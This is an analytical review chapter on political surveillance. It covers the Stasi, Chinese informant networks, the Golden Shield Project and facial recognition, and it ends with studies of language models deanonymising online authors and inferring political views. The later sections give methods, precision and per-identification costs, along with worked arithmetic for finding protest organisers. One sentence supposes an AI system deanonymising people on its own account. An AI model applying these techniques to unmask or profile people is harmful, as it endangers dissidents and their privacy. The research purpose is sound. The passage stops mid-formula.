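Evidence from the Guatemalan police archive suggests that the timing of repression affects dissent. Sullivan (2016), in *Political Repression and the Destruction of Dissident Organizations*, used confidential records from 1975 to 1985 to separate attacks on secret organising from attacks on open protest. Dissent fell significantly when the police targeted meetings, training and fundraising, but grew when they attacked protests already under way. Sullivan (2016), in *Undermining Resistance*, also found that the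 police used early repression mainly against groups with radical demands.

This is some of the best evidence for preventive repression, and it fits the idea that informants are most valuable before a movement appears in public. But the two kinds of repression target movements at different stages, and a group still meeting in secret may be easier to destroy than one that can already fill a square, even if the police use the same methods against both. The police also attacked secret organising more in places with larger and more literate populations, where the state was stronger.

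As a further test, Sullivan used the share of abuses that human rights groups documented in the previous six months. Guatemalan officials worried about losing foreign aid and loans, so publicity could change how they repressed people without directly changing what dissidents did. The results agreed with the main findings. But Sullivan concedes that human rights groups may have found it hardest to work where repression was worst, and that a single measure of publicity has to account for both kinds of repression.

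### What informants did to trust

Secret organising depends on trust, which the Stasi set out to destroy. Lichter and colleagues measured the lasting damage by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of district borders. Districts could not make laws, but each district's Stasi office chose its own surveillance strategy, so these counties should have differed mainly in how closely the Stasi watched them.

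The researchers compared such pairs of counties using a survey that followed East Germans from 1990. Conditions specific to a county could still have influenced how many informants it had, so they predicted each county's number from the average in the rest of its district. Before the war, differences between the paired counties in unemployment, voter turnout and support for extremist parties were not systematically related to the later density of informants.

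On average, informants who actively spied made up 0.38 percent of a county's population. An increase of 0.14 percentage points, or one standard deviation, had these effects:

- Trust in strangers fell by about 0.1 standard deviations in surveys from 2003 and 2008.
- People were 4.5 percentage points less likely to say they would vote.
- Monthly income fell by 84 euros, about as much as the authors would expect from 0.6 fewer years of schooling.
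- The share of time people spent unemployed rose by 1.4 percentage points.

The design depends on rather small differences. Informant density differed by 0.149 percentage points between neighbouring counties in different districts, compared with 0.121 between neighbours in the same district. Districts also differed in other kinds of surveillance. Magdeburg, for example, had 8 percent of the population but 17 percent of the tapped telephone conversations. The estimates are therefore best read as the effect of the Stasi as a whole, which is also how Lichter and colleagues interpret them.

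D'Acunto and colleagues used much the same records, survey and borders but found no relationship between surveillance and trust, education or wealth. They did find lasting conformity. People from heavily watched counties were more likely to hold mainstream political views, worried more about immigration and borrowed less. A one-standard-deviation increase in surveillance made households 3.6 percentage points more likely to hold fixed-interest savings, almost the only savings option in East Germany. Their sample included only heads of households, which might explain part of the disagreement. Surveillance probably changed people for decades, but the evidence that it did so by destroying trust is weaker.

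### China's informants

Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, argues that China's surveillance depends mainly on people and organisation, and less on cameras. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), he estimates that ordinary informants make up 0.7 to 1.1 percent of the population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people. That estimate excludes the more specialised informants whom the police recruit. He also estimates that two official watch lists cover 7.3 to 12.7 million people.

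Pei compiled these figures from yearbooks in which local governments report their achievements. Some of China's nearly 3,000 county-level jurisdictions published numbers that others kept secret, and the national totals rely on the assumption that the two groups are similar. Pei calls his estimate of the number of informants rough.

Local party organisations recruit most of these people by using power they already have over them. A student who informs may get party membership or a place in a good graduate programme, while a taxi driver who refuses may lose a licence. In WBUR's *Inside China's citizen spy network* (2024), Pei reports an average of 0.4 pieces of information per informant and concludes that about 60 percent deliver nothing. That figure is a minimum, because some informants may deliver more than one piece. If each active informant delivered four, 90 percent would be inactive.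 Given what the yearbooks advertise, officials probably get credit for the number of people they sign up, and if so, they have little reason to remove inactive informants.

Only about 3 percent of the information concerns "enemies" such as dissidents and banned religious groups, which by Pei's figures would be roughly 120,000 to 185,000 reports, presumably each year. The rest covers reactions to government policy and complaints about matters such as housing and jobs. Most of the network works more like a large opinion survey than a hunt for opponents, and it might help the government co-opt people as much as repress them.

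Pei gives several reasons for thinking technology matters less. Masks can defeat facial recognition, and dust can make cameras useless. Officials still have to check in person where people on the watch lists are, and around politically sensitive dates they may assign five people to watch one person. China also spreads this work across universities, neighbourhood committees and state companies, so it needs far fewer secret police. Pei calculates that China would have 8.5 million secret police if it had the same ratio of secret police to population as East Germany. Lichter and colleagues' figures put the number closer to 7 million, which is still several times China's uniformed police force of about 2 million.

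Pei may be right about the importance of people, but his sources can't settle how they compare with technology. Yearbooks describe the human side in some detail, while the workings of the high-tech side are secret, as he tells China Leadership Monitor. The protests against pandemic lockdowns in late 2022 also count partly against him. Most of the protesters were not on any watch list, and neither informants nor cameras gave enough warning to prevent the protests. The police then used phone locations to find people who had hidden their faces from the cameras, and crushed the protests within 48 hours.

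Pei attributes China's stability only partly to surveillance. He thinks the system could be overwhelmed if the number of people it had to watch rose from about 1 to 2 percent of the population.

### Which jobs a machine could do

In *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State* (Cheung, 2024), Pei describes a rare breakdown of what police informants do, from a police gazette in Shaanxi province. About 40 percent watch places such as railway stations and shopping centres, 50 percent pass on what they hear, and 10 percent infiltrate criminal gangs, dissident groups and underground churches. One province's figures may not represent the country, but they help show which informant tasks software could take over.

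Police can already do much of their watching with cameras and phone records. They could also use language models to read public posts and summarise complaints, although informants are most useful for reporting remarks that people would never post. Models could also sort informants' reports and check them for contradictions, as Stasi officers did when they compared several informants' accounts. But models would be poor at detecting that two neighbours whose accounts agreed shared a grudge.

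Machines would also remove a form of quiet resistance. A Chinese taxi driver can sign up as an informant and then report nothing, but a phone sends its location regardless of what its owner thinks of the government. If most human informants do little, a government could gain a lot by automating even the simplest part of their work.

Infiltration is harder to automate because the best informants have earned people's trust before the police recruit them. A friend of ten years does not have to explain why he is at a meeting. A language model could run a false identity online, and might do so for long periods in hundreds of groups at once, but a careful group could insist on meeting new members in person. An AI assistant that people already confide in would be more like a friend who informs on them.

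Some of the Stasi's methods for spreading suspicion look easier to automate. Software can write anonymous letters and rumours and fabricate compromising pictures, but it cannot enter a flat and move the furniture, as Stasi officers did. Easily made forgeries might also become less convincing once people expected them. And if a government relied mostly on sensors, people might become warier of their phones and trust their friends more. They could then leave their phones at home and talk, which was dangerous in East Germany if one of them was an informant.

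### Why the Stasi did not save the regime

In the autumn of 1989, weeks before the East German government fell, the Stasi had one of the densest informant networks in history. The network was best at watching people whom the Stasi already considered hostile. The protesters that autumn probably included many people who had hidden their views until they saw others protesting, as in Kuran's account of preference falsification. Once they were marching openly, identifying them was no longer the Stasi's main problem.

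The East German regime still needed people to stop the protesters in 1989. Soviet forces had crushed the uprising of 1953, but this time they stayed in their barracks, and the Stasi's local offices ignored Mielke's order to begin arrests.

Party leaders had also known for years that people were unhappy about shortages, economic stagnation and pollution, but had refused to reform. When Mikhail Gorbachev began reforming the Soviet Union, the senior party official Kurt Hager said that a neighbour changing his wallpaper was no reason to change one's own. Better informant reports could not have funded higher living standards or made the leadership willing to reform.

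Earlier repression may have added to the danger. *Political Imprisonment and Protest Mobilization* (Steinert and Dworschak, 2022) argues that imprisonment made protest easier in East Germany because prisoners met other dissidents in jail and came out with the standing to lead. Leipzig had an exceptionally high number of political imprisonments in 1988, and a year later it became the centre of the protests. The city may have had more dissidents to begin with, although the paper uses local surveillance records to try to account for that.

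According to its publisher's description, *Dictatorship and Information*, Martin Dimitrov's study of communist Bulgaria and China, concludes that good information helps dictatorships last longer but cannot keep them in power indefinitely. The Chinese government survived 1989 with a much poorer surveillance system than East Germany's. Pei told WBUR that China's system was severely underfunded at the time, and that some local police in the 1980s had no cameras to photograph crime scenes. The government had failed to prevent the protests in Tiananmen Square, but its soldiers obeyed the order to clear them.

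## Evidence from digital surveillance in autocracies

Pei thinks China's surveillance depends more on people than on machines. One way to check is to compare counties before and after police installed the Golden Shield Project, a national surveillance system that some counties received earlier than others. The Ministry of Public Security proposed the project in 1998. According to Xu, the first phase gave local police population databases, software that searched websites for keywords, and identity-card scanners in places such as hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a petitioner on a watch list booked a train to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. The second phase, which began in the late 2000s, added street cameras.

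### What the Golden Shield Project changed

A difference-in-differences study compares the change in an outcome in places that received a policy with the change over the same period in places that did not. The difference between the two changes is the estimated effect of the policy, assuming the outcome would have changed by the same amount in both groups without it.

Xu applied this method to about 2,860 Chinese counties, using county budgets from 1994 to 2007 for the first phase. In 2006 the ministry gave awards for excellent work on the project to about 40 prefectures, the level of government above the county, and Xu treats their counties as the ones that had finished by 2005. After 2005, those counties spent 11.6 percent more on police, prosecutors and courts than the trend in other counties would predict. The central government paid for most of the system, so equipment costs alone do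 not explain the increase.

Counties that expected trouble might have finished early and also raised their security budgets. Xu therefore tried a model that controls for the previous year's spending and found an increase of 3.6 percent. If either model is right, the true effect should lie between 3.6 and 11.6 percent. Another method, which weights the comparison counties to match the earlier spending path, gave 6.9 percent. The awards remain a problem, because they may have gone to ambitious police departments whose budgets were about to grow anyway. The data also cover only two years after the first phase ended.

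To study arrests, Xu used the second phase, in which about 660 pilot counties completed their camera systems in 2008, 2010 or 2012. The arrest data come from a US congressional commission's database of Chinese political prisoners, which is based on lists from human rights groups. Xu could identify the county for 4,531 detentions between 2006 and 2017. Once the cameras were working, pilot counties each detained about 0.1 more activists a year, on average, than other counties. This is close to a doubling, because the average county detained only 0.13 a year, but it amounts to only roughly 60 extra recorded detentions a year across all the pilot counties. Many other detentions probably went unrecorded.

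The increase in arrests holds up fairly well. It remains when Xu leaves out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is heaviest, and when he leaves out arrests over online activity. Earlier arrests did not predict which counties became pilots. By 2017, however, pilot counties were detaining no more people than other counties. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide. The other counties may also have installed cameras by then, since the pilots were meant to demonstrate the system to them.

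Xu's theory also predicts less spending on public goods. In counties with completed systems, annual welfare spending grew by about 31 million yuan less than in other counties and farm spending by about 10 million less, while security spending grew by about 29 million more. Education spending showed no clear difference. Xu argues that counties were not just moving money from welfare to the police, because the combined shortfall in welfare, farm and education spending was about 60 percent larger than the extra security spending. Without the uncertain education estimate, it was about 40 percent larger. Xu compared yuan amounts rather than percentages, so counties with large budgets influence the results most.

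The evidence from the camera phase is weaker. Pilot counties had about 2 percent fewer hospital beds and 5 percent less grain than expected, but no fewer school pupils or welfare centres. Xu counts farm output as a public good because county governments support farming. But a rapidly urbanising county may gain cameras and lose farmland at the same time, and his controls for population and local industry may not account for this. His evidence is therefore stronger on repression than on co-optation. It also doesn't show whether people protested less.

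### Facial recognition and unrest

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, looked for an effect on unrest itself. They took 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that uses software to extract events from news reports. They also searched nearly three million government procurement contracts and found about 28,000 between public security bodies and companies that make facial-recognition software. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system required to cover at least 30 million people.

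Police buy facial recognition in response to unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the following quarter. The places with the most software therefore tend to have the most unrest, even if the software reduces unrest, so simply comparing places with more and less of it would be misleading.

Beraja and colleagues got around this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people turn out but is beyond the police's control. They used a statistical procedure to find which combinations of 18 weather measures, such as thunder, rain and visibility, best predicted local unrest, including on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. They then scored how favourable each prefecture's weather was to unrest in each quarter, and compared the effect of favourable weather on unrest between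 prefectures whose police had already bought different amounts of facial recognition.

In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, a one-standard-deviation rise in the weather score increased unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the police had one standard deviation more AI than average, the increase was 0.69, about a quarter smaller. Where they had bought both more AI and more cameras, the increase was smaller by over half.

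Further checks suggest that the software itself made a difference. AI bought by bodies outside public security, such as schools and hospitals, had no clear effect on unrest, so the result does not just reflect local governments that like new technology. Cameras without facial recognition had no clear effect either, and controlling for police hiring hardly changed the estimate. The baseline result is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, but it is stronger when the model controls for population.

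The study shows that when conditions favoured unrest, it surged less in prefectures with more police AI, but not that facial recognition reduces unrest overall. In average weather, prefectures with more police AI had almost the same amount of unrest as those with less. AI may have lowered the average too, and this may have been hidden because troubled places tend to buy more of it, but the weather method cannot test this.

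Beraja and colleagues used weather to estimate how much unrest increases AI purchases. Weather alone predicted local unrest poorly, so their method also uses information about unrest elsewhere. The method splits the data at random, and the estimate varies with the split. They reported 0.38, but the median across 100 random splits was 0.24. Both estimates are positive, so the choice of split affects the size of the estimate more than the conclusion.

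### News reports and contracts as measures

Only about a quarter of the events in the unrest data were protests. The rest were "demands", such as calls for a change of policy, and "threats", such as a threatened boycott. The count could also fall while protests continued if police forces that bought facial recognition became better at keeping unrest out of the news. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally allowed reports of local unrest, that Radio Free Asia's reports give similar totals, and that all three types of event show similar effects. This makes censorship a less likely explanation, though a protest that no journalist heard about would be missing from every source.

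The contracts record what the police bought, but officers may not use a system, or may use it mainly to catch thieves. The researchers also identified contracts by supplier, so a police contract with a facial-recognition company might have been for something else. Random errors of this kind would normally make an effect look smaller than it is. The main analysis also leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40 percent of the police AI contracts in Xinjiang.

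We also do not know what the police did with the matches. They might have arrested organisers, warned people privately, or done nothing because the cameras were frightening enough on their own. This matters for selective repression because cameras that frighten everyone could reduce unrest without the police identifying any opponents.

Hiring records show that police forces that bought AI hired fewer people over the following year, and that more of the recruits took desk jobs instead of patrol jobs. This fits the idea that software lets a ruler depend on fewer agents, but the shift to desk work also gives more of them access to the data.

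### How police contracts helped AI companies

Companies gained from the purchases too. After winning a first police contract in a place with recent unrest, an AI company released about ten more software products over two years, an increase of 49 percent, and about half of them were for commercial customers. These companies were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contract in a similar place came from another part of government.

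Beraja and colleagues think access to police data helps explain this, because a company can use what it learns from the data in other products. Their results support Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz's account of a loop between surveillance and AI development. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that companies without contracts suffered, but they looked only at facial recognition, so other fields may have lost money or engineers to it. They also avoid crediting AI with most of China's political stability.

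### Internet access and killing in Syria

The Chinese studies concern a government that firmly controls its territory. In Syria's civil war, Gohdes found that the government's violence was more targeted where people had internet access than where access was limited. Online activity let the government see who its opponents were and what they were planning. A government that shuts down the network to stop its opponents from organising also loses this information.

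This is one of the few results that directly connect digital information with selective violence. It fits Kalyvas's theory, with the government getting names from the network instead of from neighbours. But the government may have cut access in places it was about to shell, and connections may have been better where its control was stronger. In either case, violence and internet access would be correlated even if nobody used the network to choose targets.

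### Digital repression and regime survival

*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) compares dictatorships around the world between 2001 and 2017. It builds an index from experts' ratings of how much each government monitored and censored social media, filtered the internet, shut down either one, and promoted social media it controlled. The index therefore combines methods that give a government information with methods that cut off that information. If Gohdes is right about Syria, these have opposite effects on how selectively a government can repress, so averaging them could hide both effects.

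When a dictatorship's score rose by one unit, slightly more than a standard deviation, the chance of at least one protest the next year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, from a baseline of 58 percent. Frantz and colleagues give Cambodia as an example. After mass protests over the 2013 election, the government blocked Facebook for a time, created a "Cyber War Team" to watch the internet and took new powers over telecommunications companies. Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. The government had also used force against the protesters, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from the digital measures.

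Torture and political killing increased as digital repression did. Frantz and colleagues conclude that digital tools complement violence by helping governments find their targets, whereas Xu expects surveillance to reduce the need for violent crackdowns. Both could be right if the police arrest more organisers and break up fewer crowds. But the measure of violence does not record whether the victims were opponents, so it cannot show that the additional violence was selective. A government that feels threatened may also increase both digital repression and violence.

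Dictatorships in the sample with more digital repression were less likely to fall, but this correlation is fragile. A one-unit difference in digital repression was associated with a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower, against a baseline of just under 4 percent. When Frantz and colleagues tested whether a given regime became safer as it increased its digital repression, the effect was close to zero. The difference between regimes was also no longer statistically significant under two other standard methods. The correlation may exist because secure, wealthy dictatorships are better able to afford surveillance. However, with only 41 collapses in the data, a real but modest effect would be hard to detect.

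### How old these systems are

Most of these data predate language models that can read and interpret ordinary text:

| Evidence | Years | Main technology |
|---|---|---|
| County spending in China | 1994–2007 | Databases, identity-card scanners, key-word searches |
| Arrests of Chinese activists | 2006–2017 | Street cameras, later with facial recognition |
| Unrest in Chinese prefectures | 2014–2020 | Facial recognition |
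| Protest and regime survival worldwide | 2001–2017 | Social media monitoring, censorship, filtering, shutdowns |

The older systems were mainly good at following people the police already had on a list, or at flagging particular words. A keyword search cannot tell a complaint from a joke, or recognise criticism that avoids the usual words. The estimates are therefore most informative about tracking known suspects and least informative about discovering unknown ones, where language models might add most. Opponents have also had years to adapt, so we cannot assume that newer systems have the same or larger effects.

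### Machines and informants

Digital surveillance might also provoke less anger than surveillance by neighbours. Xu argues in *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* that people react strongly to signs that another person is watching them, and that cameras and software give few such signs. Informants also betray people's trust, often for personal gain.

In March 2019 Xu tested this with 539 students at two Chinese universities. They read about a university that had moved students into a worse dormitory and refused to refund the difference in rent. The students in the story were considering petitioning the Ministry of Education, which could lead to interrogation and a mark on their records. Some respondents then read that the university used student informants, others that it monitored students digitally, and the rest that it did not know who was taking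 part. For the main results, Xu compared the answers that 353 of the respondents gave before and after reading this.

| Outcome | Average | Effect of informants | Effect of digital surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in other students (0–10) | 6.1 | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| Approval of the university (0–10) | 5.2 | −1.4 | No clear effect |
| Share of students expected to join in | 44% | −18 points | −16 points |

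Digital surveillance damaged trust and the university's standing less than informants did, but it discouraged collective action about as much. Respondents became less willing to join the petition mainly because they expected fewer others to join, not because they trusted other students less. This fits Kuran's model of protest. It also suggests that a ruler could get much of the deterrent effect of an informant network without the resentment.

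The comparison was not quite even, though. The description of informants was designed to remind students of betrayal and of people trading secrets for rewards, while the digital version involved no informants. A description of software that misidentified a friend might have provoked more anger. The students were also reacting to a story, and they could feel differently after living under either system for years.

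Xu looked for similar effects outside the experiment by studying the aftermath of the explosions that killed 173 people in the port of Tianjin in August 2015. Online surveillance and censorship increased sharply afterwards. A national survey of nearly 11,000 people was under way at the time, so he compared those interviewed just before the disaster with those interviewed just after. Confidence in free speech and in petitioning the government fell, but trust in other people did not. Approval of the government also fell, which Xu attributes to the accident itself. The accident could also have affected the other answers, although confidence fell more in provinces with more surveillance capacity.

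### Which machines people object to

Chinese internet users support some kinds of surveillance more than others. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, surveyed two samples of just over 1,000 users each in March and April 2023. On a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support), average support was about 3.35 for cameras in public places, 3.3 for cameras in residential areas and 2.7 for phone location tracking. Analysis of people's messages, posts, searches and purchases averaged 2.2, so respondents leaned towards opposing it on average.

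Everyone in the experiment read that surveillance helped fight crime and control the pandemic. Some also read that the state used it to collect data on everyone, to suppress dissent, or both. The examples of repression came from state media and included the use of health codes against bank depositors. Reading about both purposes reduced support for public cameras by 4 percent, residential cameras by 5.4 percent, location tracking by 11.6 percent and analysis of phone use by 12.6 percent.

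These results complicate Xu's explanation. Nobody visibly watches a phone user, but people object to phone monitoring far more than to street cameras. They seem to care how much information a system collects about them, as well as whether a human is present. Language models would also improve phone monitoring, the least popular measure, more than the others, because it depends on understanding what people write. But Chen and Zhan did not ask about informants, and their respondents might have disliked a spying neighbour even more.

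Attitudes to cameras stayed mostly favourable even where the effect was largest, so learning about repression did not turn the public against surveillance in general. Chen and Zhan describe a "resistance threshold", but their questionnaire measured support, not resistance.

### Hiding the political reason for an arrest

A government can also reduce anger by disguising why it punishes someone. In *Disguised Repression* (2024), Pan, Xu and Xu study the practice of charging dissidents with crimes unrelated to their activism. Surveillance could make this easier, since records of hotel stays or payments may reveal an affair or unpaid tax.

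In a 2022 survey experiment, 1,065 people in China read criticism of the government by an anonymous online opinion leader. Some then read that the critic had been charged with a political offense, spreading harmful information, while others read that the charge was tax evasion or soliciting prostitutes. Compared with the political charge, the non-political charges made people think worse of the critic, approve more of the arrest and become less willing to protest. Of those who read about a non-political charge, 89 percent believed the critic was guilty. Wu reran the analysis on the original data, which checks the calculations but not whether a new sample would give the same results.

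Evidence from social media supports the same conclusion. Pan, Xu and Xu collected 13.7 million posts on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, about 28 critics arrested before or during a 2013 crackdown. After the crackdown, posts about the 11 critics facing non-political charges fell sharply, while posts about the 17 facing political charges increased. Censorship or the closure of the critics' own accounts might explain some of the fall.

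Disguising the reason has a drawback for the ruler, because people who think a critic went to prison for tax evasion learn nothing about the risks of criticism. The experiment found no general increase in self-censorship. The clearest effect was among critics with less strict moral standards who read about the prostitution charge, but this was one of 15 comparisons, and chance would often produce one result that strong. A disguised charge may therefore remove one opponent quietly without the deterrent effect that Kalyvas attributes to selective punishment.

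### Answers given under censorship

People who live under surveillance may not give their honest opinion of it in a survey. Xu used paper questionnaires because an online survey might itself have made students feel watched, and he used a dispute with a university instead of one with the state to lower the risk. Chen and Zhan measured how often people answered "don't know" to political questions compared with harmless ones. Allowing for this did not change their results, but this measure detects only people who avoid a question, not people who claim to support the cameras out of fear.

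The average scores are therefore less reliable than the differences between groups. If fear raises everyone's stated support for surveillance by the same amount, it cancels out when researchers compare people who read different texts. But a text about repression may itself frighten people. In Chen and Zhan's experiment, this would have made respondents hide more of their objections, so support may have fallen more than the experiment measured. Fear is an unlikely explanation for the main result in *Disguised Repression*. The political charge was the clearest reminder that criticism is dangerous, yet respondents who read about it expressed more sympathy for the critic than those who read about a tax or prostitution charge.

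The samples are also selective. Only about half of those who began Chen and Zhan's survey completed it, and some may have stopped because the questions made them nervous. Most of Chen and Zhan's respondents were young internet users and all of Xu's were students, so neither study provides much evidence about older or rural people.

The experiments did not measure what participants did afterwards. Someone may strongly object to phone monitoring and still never protest, especially if they think, as Xu's students did, that surveillance will keep everyone else at home.

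## Tests of how well AI systems identify people

Police databases and street cameras mostly help governments follow people they already suspect. Researchers have recently tested whether language models can identify people who are not yet suspects. The tests cover three tasks that are easy to confuse. If someone anonymously posts a call for a strike, the police may want to know who wrote it, whether a particular worker agrees with it, or whether that worker will join the strike. Models can now often name the author, at least when the author has written a lot in public. They are less reliable at inferring beliefs, and there is hardly any evidence that they can predict what an individual will do.

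### Naming the author of a single text

In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one text at a time and asked who wrote it, without web access or a list of candidates. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, named the author of 55 percent of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The conference never made the reviews or their authors' names public, so the model could not have memorised the answers and had to recognise the reviewers from their other writing. When given the conference's public list of reviewers, the model named the right person for 76 percent of a sample of 2,000 reviews.

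Those reviewers were mostly specialists who publish under their own names. On Reddit, a discussion site where most people use pseudonyms, Fable 5.2 named the account behind 31 percent of recent comments. The figure was 69 percent for people who had posted more than 500 times in the same community over the past year, and 2 percent for people who had not posted there. Police who had an account name would still have to find out who owned the account.

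Fable 5.2's stated confidence was a good guide to which of its answers to trust. When its confidence was 25 percent or higher, as it was for a quarter of the public texts, it was right 87 percent of the time. Police could therefore ignore the less confident answers and be left with a fairly reliable list. Models are also improving quickly. Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months before Fable 5.2, identified only 17 percent of the Reddit comments.

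### Linking an account to a person

Models can find more people when they can search the web. Wen and Li (2026) tested this in *AgentDoxx* with 822 invented interviews. Each interview contained details about a real person who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to a web page about their work. The five best set-ups identified 47 to 48 percent of these people. For the six strongest set-ups with web search, 89 to 97 percent of high-confidence answers were correct.

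People who advertise themselves online are unusually easy to find, and Wen and Li warn against treating their results as an estimate for the whole population. They also examined 1,250 real interviews from which Anthropic had removed identifying details and could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4 percent. Nobody outside Anthropic knows who the interviewees were, so some of the 43 may be wrong, and the models may have identified others whom the researchers could not confirm.

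Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, ran the most detailed tests of deanonymization, which means linking a pseudonymous account or record to a real person. In outline, a language model summarises what someone's posts reveal about them, the system searches for people with similar details, and a model compares the most likely candidates. If the model's confidence is too low, it gives no name.

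In one test, researchers selected 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then gave a model a summary of each user's posts and let it search the web. The model correctly identified 226 people and named the wrong person 25 times, a precision of 90 percent. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct identification. A human investigator might have needed hours to identify each person.

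A larger test tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to their owners' accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At 99 percent precision, the system found 45.1 percent of the owners' accounts. An older statistical method, adapted from an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1 percent. The older method needs structured data, such as ratings or lists of job titles, whereas a language model can use details scattered through ordinary conversation.

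The system did much worse when people revealed less about themselves. Lermen and colleagues split the activity of 9,781 Reddit users into two parts, one from a general film community and one from specialist film communities, then tried to match the parts using only what users had written about films. At 99 percent precision, meaning that 99 percent of its proposed matches were correct, the system found 2.8 percent of the true matches. At 90 percent precision, it found 3.1 percent for users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1 percent for those who had mentioned ten or more.

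The Hacker News users were easier to identify than most people with something to hide. They had chosen to reveal their identities, so even with the links removed, their posts were less cautious than a dissident's would be. The Reddit test avoids this problem but has another, because two parts of one account probably resemble each other more than a person's official and secret accounts do.

Lermen and colleagues accept that recall may be lower for real users, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over. Even if it does, lower recall would reduce precision. If the model correctly identified only a tenth as many people in a group of 338 more careful users, but still named the wrong person 25 times, it would make about 23 correct identifications, so fewer than half of its answers would be right.

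Language models can have an advantage when little is known about a person, though not every model does. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Netflix attack with pools of 1,000 users. Given eight of a person's film ratings, GPT-5 and the older method both succeeded almost every time. Given only two, GPT-5 identified 79.2 percent of people, compared with 56 to 60 percent for the older method and 53.3 percent for another model, Claude 4.5.

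Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, asked an older model, GPT-4.1, to list 20 possible authors of a news article. The list included the true author 1.2 percent of the time when the model had web search and its own knowledge, and 78.1 percent of the time when it had a prepared database of journalists and their articles. Good records may therefore matter as much as a good model, and a government usually has better records than a university researcher. Desai's results suggest that the newest models have already memorized something like such a database for prominent writers.

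There is strong evidence that models can identify prolific and careless writers, but much weaker evidence that they can identify people who try to stay hidden. Many governments have less need for these methods because they can order a phone company or a domestic website to reveal who owns an account. Deanonymization would help them most with foreign platforms. It could matter more to a faction or an AI system that has no legal power to demand records.

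### Inferring political views

Identifying the author of a text does not reveal whether they would oppose the government. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could tell Republicans from Democrats. Their data covered 3,511 members of a debating site who had stated their party, and about 2,000 Reddit users whom they classified by their activity in partisan communities. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and would be about 0.5 for random guesses here.

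GPT-4o scored 0.75 on the debating site and 0.83 on Reddit when it inferred people's views from their political writing, and 0.69 and 0.80 when it used their other writing. Posts about religion, science and health revealed more than posts about sport or music. Avoiding politics online may therefore not be enough to hide one's views.

The test was easier than looking for dissidents in a dictatorship. Everyone belonged to one of two groups of nearly equal size, and the Reddit users were committed enough for fellow partisans to approve of their comments. None of them had to fear prison for supporting the wrong party. People who hide their real views out of fear might leave fewer clues, or misleading ones. But Lee and colleagues used models that are now old, and newer ones may detect more.

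Lee and colleagues found that non-political topics were more revealing when the people discussing them also tended to join political discussions. This suggests that social networks also contain useful information, but the study did not directly test inference from networks.

Faces reveal much less about political views. *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation* (2023) tested an algorithm on standardised photographs of 591 people. The algorithm's predictions had a correlation of 0.22 with political orientation after adjustment for age, gender and ethnicity, and human raters did about as well, at 0.21. If both measures follow a normal distribution, predictions this accurate would place someone on the correct side of the political midpoint about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The correlation fell to about 0.13 on ordinary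 photographs of politicians. A government whose cameras can reliably recognise known people would therefore still learn little about strangers' political views from their faces.

### Predicting what someone will do

Most people who dislike a government never organise against it, so even a perfect measure of opinion would not identify future organisers. Existing forecasts mostly predict events rather than who will organise them. Kallus (2014), in *Predicting Crowd Behavior with Big Public Data*, used more than 300,000 online sources in seven languages to predict when and where large protests would happen. Twitter posts that mentioned a future date were especially useful, perhaps because many organisers announce protests in advance. *Twitter Reveals* (2018) also concerns protests as events, and warns that false predictions would alarm the public needlessly.

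Neither work predicts which individuals will take part. Such predictions would be hard to test, because a government that arrests someone for what they might do never learns whether they would have done it. The person may not know either, as with the tipping points in Kuran's model. Predicting who will take part is the most important of the three tasks for preventive repression, but it has the least evidence behind it.

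### Searching for 10,000 organisers

The false alarms that Anastasopoulos and Lian warn about also arise in a search for protest organisers. Suppose a country has 10 million adults, of whom 10,000 organise protests, a base rate of one in 1,000. A system finds 90 percent of the organisers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It flags 9,000 organisers and 99,900 other people, so only about 8 percent of the people it flags are organisers.

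The police could then run a second check on everyone flagged. Suppose it keeps 90 percent of the organisers and wrongly keeps 5 percent of the others, and its errors are independent of those of the first check. Then 8,100 organisers and 4,995 other people remain, and precision rises to 62 percent. Lermen and colleagues paid at most $4 to investigate a profile. At that price, the second check would cost about $436,000, or $54 for each organiser who remains on the list.

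That is very little money for a government. The price is only a rough guide, though, because deciding whether someone organises protests differs from finding out who they are. Nearly 5,000 innocent people would still be on the list. A ruler might accept this, since convincing people that the police choose carefully can matter more than choosing carefully.

The errors would be far worse if the police used a system that only inferred political views. A tool that classified about 80 percent of each group correctly, roughly the best result from non-political Reddit posts, would flag 8,000 organisers and almost 2 million other people. Only 0.4 percent of the people it flagged would be organisers.

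A system can also reduce false alarms by giving a name only when it is very confident. Lermen and colleagues estimated what this would achieve when few people have a match to find. Let π be the share of people who have a match, *t* the share of those whom the system matches correctly, *m* the share whom it matches to the wrong person, and *f* the share of people without a match to whom it nevertheless assigns one. Then

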